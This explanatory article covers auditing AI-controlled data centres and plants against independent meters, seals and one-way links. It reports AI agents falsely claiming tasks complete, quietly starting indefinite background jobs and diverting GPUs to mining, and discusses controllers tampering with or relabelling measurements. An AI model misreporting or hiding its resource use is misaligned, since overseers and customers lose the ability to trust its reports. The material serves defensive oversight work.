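# Auditing an AI-controlled facility: checking reported resource use against independent evidence

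## What an AI-controlled facility reports, and why its own records are not enough

Auditing an AI-controlled facility means checking its software's reports of electricity, machine time, water or material use against evidence that the software did not produce. The facility may be a data centre, a factory or a warehouse. The controller is the AI system that sets the cooling, assigns work to machines, and starts and stops equipment. It usually writes the records too, because the sensor readings and commands already pass through it. An auditor, such as a regulator or a customer paying for machine time, checks those records and does not depend on the controller.

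Consumption is how much of a resource the facility used in a period, and allocation is how that consumption was divided among uses. The facility can report consumption correctly but allocation incorrectly, and the two kinds of error need different checks.

### What controllers do and what they record

The best-known case is data-centre cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind put in charge of cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and the system picks the combination that meets its safety limits and has the lowest predicted use. It sends these actions to the site, where a local control system checks them against its own limits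 before carrying them out. Human operators can switch out of AI control at any time.

A system like this can keep detailed records of its readings, predictions and commands. But both layers of checking apply only to the commands, and would stop one that let a server room overheat. Neither verifies that a sensor reading or a weekly energy total is true.

Job scheduling is the more recent case. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial in London of Emerald Conductor, software that lowers a computing cluster's power draw when the electricity grid is under strain. The cluster had 96 GPUs, the accelerator chips that do most AI computing. Conductor works through SLURM, a widely used program that decides which job runs on which machine. It limits the power of individual chips and pauses or delays low-priority jobs. To do this, it tracks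 in real time the active jobs, the resources each one holds and its priority, along with second-by-second power readings from the chips. During the trial, the grid partners sent 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all of them. In one surprise test, it cut its draw by about 30% within 40 seconds. Most of the team work for Emerald AI, which makes the software, and others work for NVIDIA and Oracle, so the results come largely from interested parties. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes an earlier trial of the same software, which covered 212 jobs on 256 GPUs in Phoenix.

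Based on these two cases, an auditor can expect four kinds of record: sensor readings, a log of commands, energy totals, and job records. Each job record states what a resource was used for, when, and how much of it was used. Some figures will be estimates. For instance, Conductor estimates the power of a whole rack using a model that takes the chip readings and accounts for processors, networking and storage.

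Well-documented controllers are still rare. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, sorted 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had tested their method only in simulation, while 5 had reached physical hardware or a working facility. None of the 28 accounted for water. One person sorted the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are rough. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* documents one of the exceptions, reporting 2,000 hours of experiments in which AI directly controlled air-cooling units in a large production data centre.

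Companies are now extending this kind of control. NVIDIA (2026) presents its Mission Control software as a way to manage liquid-cooled data centres, where computing, power and cooling must be coordinated, and a second NVIDIA post (2026) covers the AI agents the company uses in running GPU clusters. For industrial plants, Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes planned agents that would recommend or initiate corrective actions, while staff keep the critical decisions. Software that runs computing, power and cooling together probably also holds the records of all three. If so, an auditor who compares the cooling log with the job log is no longer comparing records from separate systems that might contradict each other.

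Operators' own figures also have a mixed history. Google reported in 2016 that an earlier advisory version of its system had cut cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that critics later faulted this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The saving of around 30% that Gamble and Gao gave for the autonomous version is also Google's own number. FLUIX AI (2026), whose software took direct control of cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, announced a "modeled" saving of 0.4 MWh a day. None of this implies dishonesty, because a saving is the difference between what a site used and what it would have used otherwise, and the second number has to be estimated. Consumption is easier to establish because a meter can measure it, provided that the auditor can trust how the readings get from the meter into the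 report.

### A data hall observed for one week

The same invented example illustrates every step of the audit. A data hall contains 1,025 accelerators (AI chips). The controller reports that 1,000 are in service and 25 are switched off. For one week (168 hours), it reports 218.4 MWh of electricity use: 168 MWh for computing, 42 for cooling and 8.4 for losses in the electrical equipment. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use or available for one hour. The controller reports 168,000 of these for the week: 80,000 for project A, 50,000 for project B, 8,000 for maintenance and 30,000 idle.

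Each accelerator draws 1 kW on average, including its share of the server's power use. This figure is rounded but realistic. The London cluster in the Conductor trial works out to about 1.35 kW of capacity per GPU, and two older US clusters that Williams and colleagues used work out to 0.75 kW per GPU.

The reported figures are consistent with each other, so an auditor who had only the report would find nothing wrong with it. Running 1,000 accelerators for 168 hours gives 168,000 accelerator-hours and, at 1 kW per accelerator, uses 168 MWh. The three energy figures add up to the reported total, and so do the four entries for machine time.

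The report could still be false in two ways. In case 1, the 25 accelerators that the controller reports as switched off ran all week. In case 2, they were off, but 4,200 of the hours booked to project A went to something else.

| | Reported | True in case 1 | True in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators running | 1,000 | 1,025 | 1,000 |
| Project A (accelerator-hours) | 80,000 | 80,000 | 75,800 |
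| Project B | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Maintenance | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Idle | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Use that the report does not disclose | 0 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Total accelerator-hours | 168,000 | 172,200 | 168,000 |
| Computing (MWh) | 168 | 172.2 | 168 |
| Cooling and losses (MWh) | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Total electricity (MWh) | 218.4 | 222.6 | 218.4 |

Both cases involve 4,200 accelerator-hours of undisclosed work, so any difference in how easily an auditor finds it comes from the kind of misstatement, not its size. For simplicity, the table omits the cooling and losses that the extra machines in case 1 would add, about 1.3 MWh at the hall's reported ratios.

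### Four claims in one report

A report like this one contains four separate claims about the week, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The first is how much energy the facility consumed, 218.4 MWh. This is a physical quantity, so an auditor can check it with a meter on the supply cable without knowing what the hall was doing.

The report then divides that amount, assigning 168 MWh to computing and 42 MWh to cooling, and books 80,000 accelerator-hours to project A. Checking that the parts add up to the whole takes a few minutes and is worth doing, but a wrong division can also add up. To test the division, the auditor needs measurements from further inside the building or records of which machines ran which jobs.

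The purpose of each part is a separate claim. "Project A" is a label that a person or a program attached to a job, and it can be wrong. In case 2, 80,000 hours ran under project A's account, but not all of them served project A. Electricity meters don't measure what work is for, so the auditor has to look at the work itself or at traces it leaves behind.

The last claim is completeness, which means that nothing is missing. Reports seldom state it outright, but a reader who accepts the total as the site's consumption has also accepted that every use has an entry. Completeness is hard to test from the records alone. An auditor can check a doubtful entry by looking for the work behind it, but has no entry to start from when a use was left out. The auditor has to start with evidence from outside the records, such as a count of the machines on the floor. In the example, 1,025 accelerators could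 have supplied 172,200 accelerator-hours in the week, and the report accounts for 168,000. The only evidence that the remaining 4,200 went unused is the statement that 25 machines were off.

### Hidden use, relabelled use, and how they arise

Case 1 is hidden use, consumption that the report leaves out. It makes the first and last of the four claims false, because the hall consumed more than 218.4 MWh and something is missing from the records. Case 2 is relabelled use, consumption that the report includes but assigns to the wrong purpose. The total is right and no consumption is missing, but the stated purpose is false for 5.25% of project A's hours.

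These terms describe where the consumption ended up in the report, but not whether it got there through error, omission or falsification.

- An error is a wrong value from a process that was working towards the right one, such as a drifting sensor or a job counted twice.
- An omission is the absence of something that belongs in the record. A list of machines may be out of date, or nobody may have told the controller to log a certain kind of task.
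- Falsification means that the controller had the correct value, or had what it needed to work it out, and recorded a different one.

Defining falsification by the data the controller held avoids a dispute about whether an AI system can intend to deceive. It also lets the auditor look for a correct value stored in one place and a different value reported in another.

Both cases could have innocent causes. In case 1, a technician may have returned the 25 accelerators to service after a repair while the inventory still listed them as off. In case 2, someone may have submitted a batch of jobs under the wrong account. The controller may also have run unauthorized work and written the report to hide it. The 4.2 MWh would be the same either way. Measurement can establish that a misstatement exists and how large it is, but an auditor needs to investigate its cause before concluding that the report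 was falsified.

### What AI agents have misreported so far

The most direct evidence that an AI system's account of its own work can be false comes from a study that did not involve facility control. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on a server. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions through software tools. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper has eleven main case studies and five others in which the researchers' attempt did not produce the failure they expected.

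The paper reports that "in several cases" agents said a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted them. It gives no exact count, but its discussion names two examples. In case study 1, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own email software instead and reported the secret deleted. The agent's owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. In case study 7, an agent under pressure from an upset researcher announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute itself and kept replying whenever somebody new addressed it. It had also said a record of people's names was gone after removing them from its stored files, although the names were still in the running conversation.

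Case study 4 is closer to the concerns of a resource audit. A researcher asked an agent to monitor a file. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. This was accurate, but the agent did not mention that the task would now use the owner's computing resources indefinitely. That is an omission in the sense above and, on a very small scale, a hidden use.

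It is unclear how far this applies to a data hall. The study shows that such misreports happen, but not how often, since Shapira and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to estimate failure rates. In the later web version, they add that their setup did not follow the security recommendations of OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on. One agent in the study also resisted pressure to alter records. In case study 14, a researcher pressed it to correct a bank account number by editing stored email records directly. The agent shared storage with the email server, so the researcher argued that it had the technical means, but it kept refusing through several rounds of persuasion.

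Agents have misused resources in other documented cases. In the ROME incident, for example, an agent in training diverted GPU capacity to cryptocurrency mining. Agents have also altered their own logs. These cases do not show that facility controllers generally divert resources or falsify records. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Williams and colleagues describe a controller that falsified its records, though neither set out to look for one.

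The type of controller probably matters too. A neural network that only chooses cooling settings does not write reports, so a false figure in its records most likely comes from an error in a sensor or the surrounding software. A language-model agent that schedules jobs and then writes the customer's summary could fail in all the ways that the study recorded. Many facilities may eventually combine information from both kinds of system in one report.

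### Why agreement between the controller's records proves little

Asking the controller for more records may not settle an auditor's doubts about a report, because those records can all repeat the same error. The controller could supply a dashboard, job records, a cooling log and a list of machines in service, and in case 1 they would all agree. If the database behind them lists 25 accelerators as off, every document that draws on it will leave out those accelerators' work.

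*Agents of Chaos* describes a small example of this in case study 15. Two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, including the one on the chat service Discord. Both agents rejected the email, and each took the other's verdict as support. Both had relied on the owner's Discord account, and they settled the matter by asking that account for confirmation. Their conclusion was correct, but if an impostor had controlled the account, they would have received the same reassurance and agreed just as firmly.

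A short calculation gives the size of the effect. An auditor holds some odds that a report is correct. When a further record agrees with the report, the rule for updating those odds is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the report is correct ÷ chance of agreement if the report is wrong)

Suppose the auditor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the report, which is a 10% chance that it is wrong in the way case 1 describes. A second record from the same database would agree with the report whether the report was right or wrong. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 no matter how many such records the auditor checks.

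Suppose the auditor has an independent meter, one whose readings reach the auditor without passing through anything the controller can change. Suppose also, for illustration, that the meter would agree with a correct report 95 times in 100, but with a report that is 4.2 MWh short only 5 times in 100. The fraction is then 95/5, or 19. One agreeing reading raises the odds that the report is correct from 9 to 1 to 171 to 1, so the chance that it is wrong in this way falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

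Records from a single source still have some value. If the energy total and the job records pass through different programs on their way to the report, agreement between them rules out some accidental errors, and a disagreement is always worth investigating. Sources can also be more or less independent. In the London trial, Williams and colleagues checked the chips' power readings against rack meters belonging to Nebius, the company that hosted the cluster. The meters were a separate source, so they could expose a faulty sensor. The team also used the rack data to train the model that estimates total power, so agreement between that model and the meters would be weaker evidence.

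A record helps the auditor check a report only if it would have been different had the report been false, and that depends on how the report is false. The independent meter helps in case 1 because the hidden accelerators draw power through the cable it measures. In case 2, the meter reads 218.4 MWh whether or not project A received all of its hours, so the fraction is again 1 and the auditor's odds remain 9 to 1.

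## Drawing the boundary and installing meters the controller cannot reach

An independent meter can expose a false total only if all of the electricity passes through it. Before installing anything, the auditor therefore has to list the facility's assets, what enters and leaves it, and what it can store. The auditor then walks the site to find whatever the list missed and chooses where to measure. After that, the auditor installs, calibrates and seals the instruments, and sends the readings out by a route that the controller has no part in.

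### Listing what crosses the boundary

The auditor draws a boundary around the facility and counts every inflow and outflow across it. Existing walls make good boundaries because they leave few places to cross. Nuclear inspectors use them this way. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) lists the provisions of a nuclear verification agreement, in which containment helps define the areas that inspectors keep accounts for and lets them concentrate measurements at a few key points. A data hall with its own electrical room suits this approach. If the hall shares chillers with the hall next door, the auditor must either draw the boundary around both halls or meter the chilled water going to each.

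The list for the example data hall is short.

| Item | Role | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid feed | Inflow | Energy through every incoming cable |
| Generators | Inflow, with a fuel tank as a store | Electrical output, and fuel level at the start and end of the week |
| Batteries | Store | Charge at the start and end of the week |
| Cooling water | Carries heat out; top-up water comes in | Flow, temperatures on both sides, top-up volume |
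| Network links | Data in and out | Every fibre, maintenance connection and radio |
| Accelerators | Assets | Number, identity, position, whether they have power |

Stores matter because a facility can take in energy one week and use it the next, and larger stores matter more. The hall averages 1.3 MW (218.4 MWh over 168 hours). If its batteries can carry it for ten minutes, a full charge holds about 0.22 MWh. That is roughly a twentieth of the 4.2 MWh at issue in case 1, so two readings of the charge level are enough. The generators need more attention. A diesel generator produces about 3.7 kWh per litre, so a contribution of 4.2 MWh would lower the tank by about 1,100 litres. The auditor can check for that with a dipstick and the fuel delivery notes, even if the generator's own meter is wrong.

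### Walking the site

The first draft of the list usually comes from the operator's drawings and the controller's inventory, which are among the records under audit. The auditor therefore follows the cables in person, from the incoming transformer through each distribution board to each rack, and writes down anything missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's use of AI chips, notes that inspectors may need to rule out hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

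Network links are easier to miss than power cables. In *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside an industrial network. Such a link is part of the network's edge, though it may not appear on any diagram. A maintenance modem in a chiller cabinet would be a typical case.

The auditor also counts the accelerators. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include this among their physical inspections and suggest matching each chip to a unique identifier, though they warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined adversary. Suppose the hall holds its 1,025 accelerators in 41 racks of 25, and the controller reports that only rack 41 is switched off. The auditor counts 41 racks, confirms the total number of accelerators,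 and finds rack 41 dark at 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

That observation covers only one hour on Tuesday morning, so the auditor needs instruments for the other 167 hours of the week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check how organisations use AI chips, rates on-site inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

### Choosing where to measure

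A meter on the grid feed checks the reported total, but it must be accurate because the discrepancy is small compared with the total. A meter of accuracy class 0.5, a common grade for billing large customers, errs by up to about 0.5% over most of its range. In case 1, the hall really uses 222.6 MWh, so the error is up to about 1.1 MWh, well below the missing 4.2 MWh. A clamp-on probe with a 2% error could be wrong by 4.5 MWh on the same cable, which is more than the missing amount.

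Moving the meter closer to the equipment makes the same problem much easier. If the report were correct, a meter on the cable to rack 41 would read zero. In case 1 it reads about 25 kW, a difference too large for even a 5% meter error to explain.

Closer meters also reduce guesswork about what else the cable supplies. Scher and Thiergart describe power accounting, which compares a data centre's actual draw with the draw expected from the number and type of its chips. They say this becomes difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other computers. Baker and colleagues identify a related source of error, which is that somebody must estimate and subtract the consumption of each extra piece of equipment behind a meter, such as cooling or networking.

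Finer metering costs more. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings from individual chips may require altered servers with a device between each chip and its power supply. For the example hall, a reasonable compromise is to meter the grid feed, the generator output, the feed to the cooling plant, and each of the 41 racks separately.

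Auditors can also use instruments other than electricity meters. The table below gives the typical rated error for each kind, and poor installation can increase any of these errors.

| Instrument | Typical error | Cost | Claims it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter on the grid feed | 0.2–0.5% | Low, usually in place already | Total consumption, and completeness for grid electricity |
| Rack meter | About 1% | Moderate, one per rack | Division between uses; completeness, for racks reported off |
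| Clamp-on current probe | 1–3% | Low, no shutdown needed | Total or division, depending on the cable |
| Heat balance on the cooling water | 2–5% | Moderate | Total, as a cross-check |
| Water meter | 1–2% | Low | Water consumption; electricity only loosely |
| Network counter | Near zero for bytes | Low to moderate | Completeness of the list of links; hints about purpose |
| Camera | Gives no quantity | Moderate, plus time to review | Completeness of the list of assets |

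The utility meter is the best value because the electricity supplier already owns it, reads it and has it calibrated. But it gives only a site-wide total, which misses electricity the site generates itself. A clamp-on probe closes around a cable without cutting it, so the auditor can fit one in an afternoon. It measures only current, so calculating power also requires the voltage and the timing between the two. Without those, the power estimate is less accurate.

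A heat balance works because nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. The heat removed equals the flow of water, times its heat capacity, times its rise in temperature. Carrying away the hall's 1,000 kW of computing heat with a 10 °C rise takes about 24 litres of water a second. The 25 extra accelerators in case 1 would increase the rise to 10.25 °C. Two thermometers that are each wrong by 0.1 °C could hide most of that 0.25 °C increase, so a heat balance would confirm a large discrepancy but probably not find this one. Water use is an even less precise check. If the hall removed its computing heat purely by evaporation, it would use around 250 cubic metres of water in the week. Case 1 would add about 6 cubic metres, which a few warm days could also explain.

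Network counters record how much data crosses a link and when. Heavy traffic to a rack that the controller reports as off would be strong evidence of hidden use. The auditor cannot tell from a byte count what a job was for, and encryption limits what can be learned from the contents. Scher and Thiergart also want cameras aimed at the chips, to show that nobody adds, removes or modifies any, and jointly monitored doors through which all equipment has to pass. A camera on the hall's loading door would show whether equipment had moved in or out between visits, which could change the count of 1,025.

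No instrument in the table detects case 2, because relabelling a job does not change the racks' power draw, heat output or position. Network traffic might differ, but a counter alone would not show which pattern came from a correctly labelled job.

### What a meter needs in order to be independent

A meter is independent only if the controller cannot reach any of the six things that affect the reading on its way to the auditor, so owning the meter is not enough.

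- The sensor has to be the auditor's own. A second display connected to the controller's sensor repeats whatever that sensor reports.
- The power supply must not depend on a circuit that the controller can switch off. The cameras that the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses at nuclear sites have long-lasting batteries for this reason.
- The clock must not take its time from the facility's network. In the example hall, a clock that is wrong by an hour puts about 1.3 MWh in the wrong place, which matters if consumption changes around the start or end of the week.
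- The network path should carry the readings to the auditor without passing through the controller's servers.
- Calibration should use a reference instrument that the auditor controls, and the auditor should repeat it after any repair.
- Custody has to be continuous. Someone who had the meter to themselves for a day could have altered it before it ever reached the site.

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience with protecting monitoring equipment from tampering. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) explains that IAEA equipment must stay in a sealed enclosure during shipment, storage and installation whenever an unauthorised person could get at it. A locked cabinet qualifies only if the lock and cabinet have passed a test for that purpose. Before the agency approves a device, experts look for weaknesses in it, assuming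 that the attacker is the facility operator with help from its government.

An auditor on a small budget may have to share a meter with the operator. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes how the IAEA handles this. The shared device stays under seal, the operator may not open it without an inspector present, and the agency approves and installs every software update. The agreement must also cover calibration. These rules inconvenience the operator when a device breaks, and partners often ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that, without adequate protection, the IAEA could only answer "I don't know" when asked whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with its data.

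Their presentation also includes an easily adopted rule that inspectors should not show the operator their data until the operator has made its declaration. Every measurement has some error, and an operator who saw the data first could adjust the declaration to exploit that error. In the data hall, the controller should file its weekly report before it gets access to the auditor's readings, and the auditor should check that no copy of those readings is on a server the controller can search.

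Meters that fail these tests are still worth reading. Tolk and Zendel allow inspectors to use an operator's untrusted instruments as an additional consistency check. The hosting company's rack meters in the London trial could be used this way, though an auditor would still want to know who could change their settings.

### Seals and one-way links

A seal shows whether somebody has opened an enclosure, but it does not keep them out. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) states, "Seals are not locks!" The auditor has to inspect a seal to find out whether it is broken, and if it is, the readings since the last inspection are suspect.

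Seals therefore take a lot of labour to verify. The IAEA reports that it has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, along with over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency verified over 17,000 seals in 2021 and has been looking for a replacement that inspectors can verify in the field.

The number of surfaces to seal depends heavily on the design. Tolk and colleagues require a sealed enclosure or conduit around the sensor, any cable carrying raw data and the electronics that process it. They describe a facility whose builders ran long cables from the sensors to the electronics without that protection. Workers later had to retrofit several hundred metres of conduit with sealed junction boxes, and inspectors had to check all of it. Placing the electronics close to the sensors would have avoided most of this work.

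The cheaper design adds a digital signature to each reading next to the sensor. A signature is a short code computed from the reading with a secret key. If anyone alters the reading, the code no longer matches. A signed reading can therefore travel over ordinary cables and even be stored on the operator's computers. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation that sends signed data over the host country's own network. For the data hall, this means small sealed meters that sign their readings internally, so the cables running from them across the building don't need protection.

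A meter also needs protection from commands. NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode* defines a data diode as a device that "allows data to travel only in one direction". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an optical version. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser, so no data can travel back. If the auditor puts the meter at the sending end, nobody can use the link to change its settings.

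The same draft proposes fibre splitters so that the operator can see exactly what leaves the building. A splitter joins glass fibres so that incoming light continues down two of them. It contains no electronics, so an inspector can check it under a microscope. Splitters could make a separate data link easier for an operator to accept, since an unexplained cable leading out of a data hall is a security problem.

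NCSC stresses that a diode ensures only the direction of the data, so a one-way link does not block false readings. The auditor's computer also cannot request that a lost reading be resent, so the meter should keep its own copy of the readings for collection at the next visit.

All of this needs some supervision. Cankaya would not rely on seals alone and bases the frequency of checks on how quickly a problem could arise. People entering the building, the cabling of the auditor's devices and the outside perimeter need continuous watching. Occasional checks of a random sample are enough to inspect the seals and confirm that the sensors behave as specified.

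### Two meters that count as one

A second meter helps protect against a fault in the first, but much less than expected if the two have something in common.

In the earlier calculation, agreement from one independent meter multiplied the auditor's odds by 95/5, or 19. Agreement from two fully separate meters would multiply them by 19 × 19, or 361, raising odds of 9 to 1 to 3,249 to 1.

Suppose that both meters send their readings through one gateway, a device that collects data from several instruments and passes it on, and that a fault or tampering in the gateway accounts for 4 percentage points of each meter's 5% chance of false agreement. If the report is wrong, the gateway makes both meters agree with it 4% of the time, and separate errors in both meters add only about 0.01%. The second meter then raises the factor from 19 to about 22.5 (0.9025 ÷ 0.0401) instead of to 361.

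NCSC describes gateways and network switches as high-value targets because each handles the data of many devices, so compromising one affects all of those devices.

Shared calibration is harder to notice because the meters can still have separate cables and makers. Suppose a technician adjusts both grid meters against a reference that reads 2% low. In case 1 the hall uses 222.6 MWh, and both meters show about 218.1. The auditor can't find the fault by comparing the meters, because they agree with each other. They also agree, within their normal error, with the false report of 218.4.

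To find dependencies that readings share, the auditor can trace each reading back and list every device, supply, clock, reference instrument and person it depended on. Anything that appears on two lists could make both readings wrong at once. The heat balance is useful here, despite being inaccurate, because a thermometer and a flow meter share very little with an electricity meter.

### How readings can agree and still be wrong

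The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It attacked the equipment controlling centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and changed how they ran, while showing the operators readings from normal operation. Those readings were consistent with each other because they all came through the equipment the worm had taken over. A vibration sensor with its own cable and recorder would probably have revealed the change.

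Research on electricity grids reached a similar conclusion mathematically. Grid operators have thousands of slightly inaccurate readings and use them to estimate the state of the network, meaning the voltages throughout it. The software finds the state that fits the readings best. It then computes the residual, the difference between each reading and the value which that state implies:

residual = actual readings − readings implied by the best-fitting state

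Checking for large residuals usually reveals a broken meter. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that this check can fail against an attacker who understands the network and controls enough of its meters. If the false readings together describe a state that the grid could be in, the residual is no larger than before and no alarm sounds. Later researchers found that grid operators can prevent this by protecting a well-chosen subset of the meters.

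Each independent meter rules out some false reports that would otherwise pass. In the data hall, a controller that can alter the total and all three of its parts can always make them add up. Once the auditor has an independent meter on the grid feed, the parts in case 1 must add up to 222.6 MWh, so the controller can't leave the 4.2 MWh out of the accounts. It could still report that energy under the wrong heading, for example as extra cooling, until the auditor meters the cooling feed too.

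*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies the problem from inside the system. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The paper provides four text datasets in which each example includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. In a trusted portion of each dataset, overseers understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering. In the rest, tampering sometimes happened, but the overseers don't know when. When every measurement is positive, a detection method has to decide whether the outcome really occurred. The paper concludes that both the techniques and the datasets had significant room for improvement.

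Progress since then looks partial. In 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested a related method that looks for unusual activity inside a language model as a sign that it is working differently from normal. Their detectors did well on some tasks, but none did well on every task and model tested. An auditor would also need access to the controller's internals and data from a set of trustworthy weeks to use as a baseline. For now, separate meters are the more dependable way to check whether a facility's readings are genuine.

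### Metering chip-hours, and the equipment still missing

For data centres, Baker and colleagues propose counting chip-hours (the same as accelerator-hours) with electricity meters on the power distribution unit, essentially an industrial power strip, that feeds each server. They would add tamper-evident packaging and video cameras to detect anyone bypassing the meter, and would compare the readings with cooling equipment, electrical infrastructure and heat output. In case 1 of the example, a meter on the unit feeding rack 41 would show that 25 accelerators had power for 168 hours, which is the missing 4,200 accelerator-hours.

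According to the same paper, chip-hours are fairly easy to verify because cloud companies already bill by them and they leave many physical traces. But they are only a coarse measure of how much computing took place, since by the paper's figures the share of a chip's computing capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%. Inferring the kind of computation from the current a chip draws is a separate and harder task.

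Ordinary meters can already do the basic measurement, but auditors still lack equipment that would withstand an owner determined to defeat it and that the owner could trust not to spy. Baker and colleagues list both the sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures as open problems. They say somebody must either design and manufacture suitable sensors or identify existing ones that would do. Small error margins might require a sensor for every chip, or millions across the industry. One per rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

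Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that sensors for chip activity were one to three years away, and that mass production could take many months or a couple of years. Brundage and colleagues describe their highest level of assurance as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". It combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The 2026 survey of hardware methods cites their assessment and does not suggest that the situation has changed. Cankaya is more optimistic and argues that a system based mainly on network taps could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. The design target is a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has yet shown that a working system can meet it.

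An auditor of a single hall has an easier job than these proposals assume. They are designed for an opponent such as a government, which can build perfect copies of a sealed enclosure and practise on them. The hall needs 41 rack meters, and a controller that is only software can't open a cabinet. It may still be able to get a technician to open one, for instance by sending a maintenance order for the meter. Staff should therefore know which devices belong to the auditor and accept instructions about them only from the auditor. If the operator itself wants to mislead the auditor, the meters need protection closer to what the international proposals describe.

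### Warehouses and process plants

In a warehouse, most inflows are deliveries and the stores are the shelves, so the auditor spends more effort counting stock than measuring electricity. Carriers keep their own delivery records, which provide independent evidence just as a utility's meter readings do. A weighbridge at the gate and a camera over each loading bay record goods that have no paperwork. An electric forklift or robot that charges outside the boundary brings in energy in its battery without passing a meter.

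A process plant is harder to audit because material changes form. The auditor has to list the feedstock, fuel and water coming in, the product and waste going out, and the contents of tanks and pipes. The list also has to include losses through vents, flares, leaks and evaporation, which seldom have good meters. The most reliable readings are often at the point of sale, because any error in the meter there costs either the buyer or the seller money and gives that party a reason to dispute it.

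The controller at either kind of site may also operate robots, cranes or valves. A seal on a meter offers less assurance when the controller operates a robotic arm that can reach it, so the auditor should place the meters behind a barrier the machines cannot cross or out of their reach.

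## Comparing measured inflows with reported uses

With independent meters in place, the auditor can compare what entered the facility with the uses that the controller reported. The discrepancy is whatever remains after allowing for changes in stock:

discrepancy = opening stock + inflows − outflows − reported uses − closing stock

A positive discrepancy means the facility took in more than the report accounts for. A negative one means reported use exceeds the metered supply, perhaps because a power source has no meter or the controller counted something twice.

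In the data hall, the stock terms cancel if the batteries hold the same charge at the start and end of the week and the generators don't run. In case 1, the auditor's meter on the grid feed reads 222.6 MWh and the reported uses add up to 218.4 MWh, so the discrepancy is 4.2 MWh. This figure still excludes the extra cooling and losses that the 25 hidden accelerators would cause, which come to about 1.3 MWh. If the controller also left those out of its report, the discrepancy would be about 5.5 MWh and easier to find.

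Even a correct report would rarely give a discrepancy of exactly zero, because every figure in the calculation has some error. The auditor therefore has to work out how large a discrepancy those errors alone could produce.

### How measurement errors combine

The standard error of a figure is the typical size of its error. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard error of the true value and about 95% within two. The example uses these values:

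| Figure | Amount (MWh) | Standard error | Standard error (MWh) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid feed | 222.6 | 0.2% | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Computing | 168 | 0.5% | 0.840 | 0.706 |
| Cooling | 42 | 1% | 0.420 | 0.176 |
| Electrical losses | 8.4 | 10% | 0.840 | 0.706 |
| Total | | | | 1.786 |

The figure for losses is the least certain because a controller usually calculates losses instead of measuring them.

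Independent errors partly cancel, so the auditor adds their squares and takes the square root. The squares sum to 1.786, which gives a standard error of about 1.34 MWh for the discrepancy. Adding the four errors directly would give 2.55 MWh, but the error would be that large only if all four pushed the discrepancy in the same direction.

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest ones contribute most to the combined error. Losses make up less than 4% of the hall's electricity, yet they add as much uncertainty as computing does. A perfect feed meter would reduce the combined error only from 1.34 to 1.26 MWh, while measuring the losses to within 2% would reduce it to 1.05 MWh. An auditor with money for one more instrument should probably spend it on measuring the losses.

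### Material unaccounted for

This calculation comes from nuclear inspection, where the discrepancy is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) gives the formula as:

MUF = (PB + X) − (Y + PE)

PB is the stock the operator measured at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the stock measured at the end. Inspectors calculate MUF separately for each plant area that has its own accounts.

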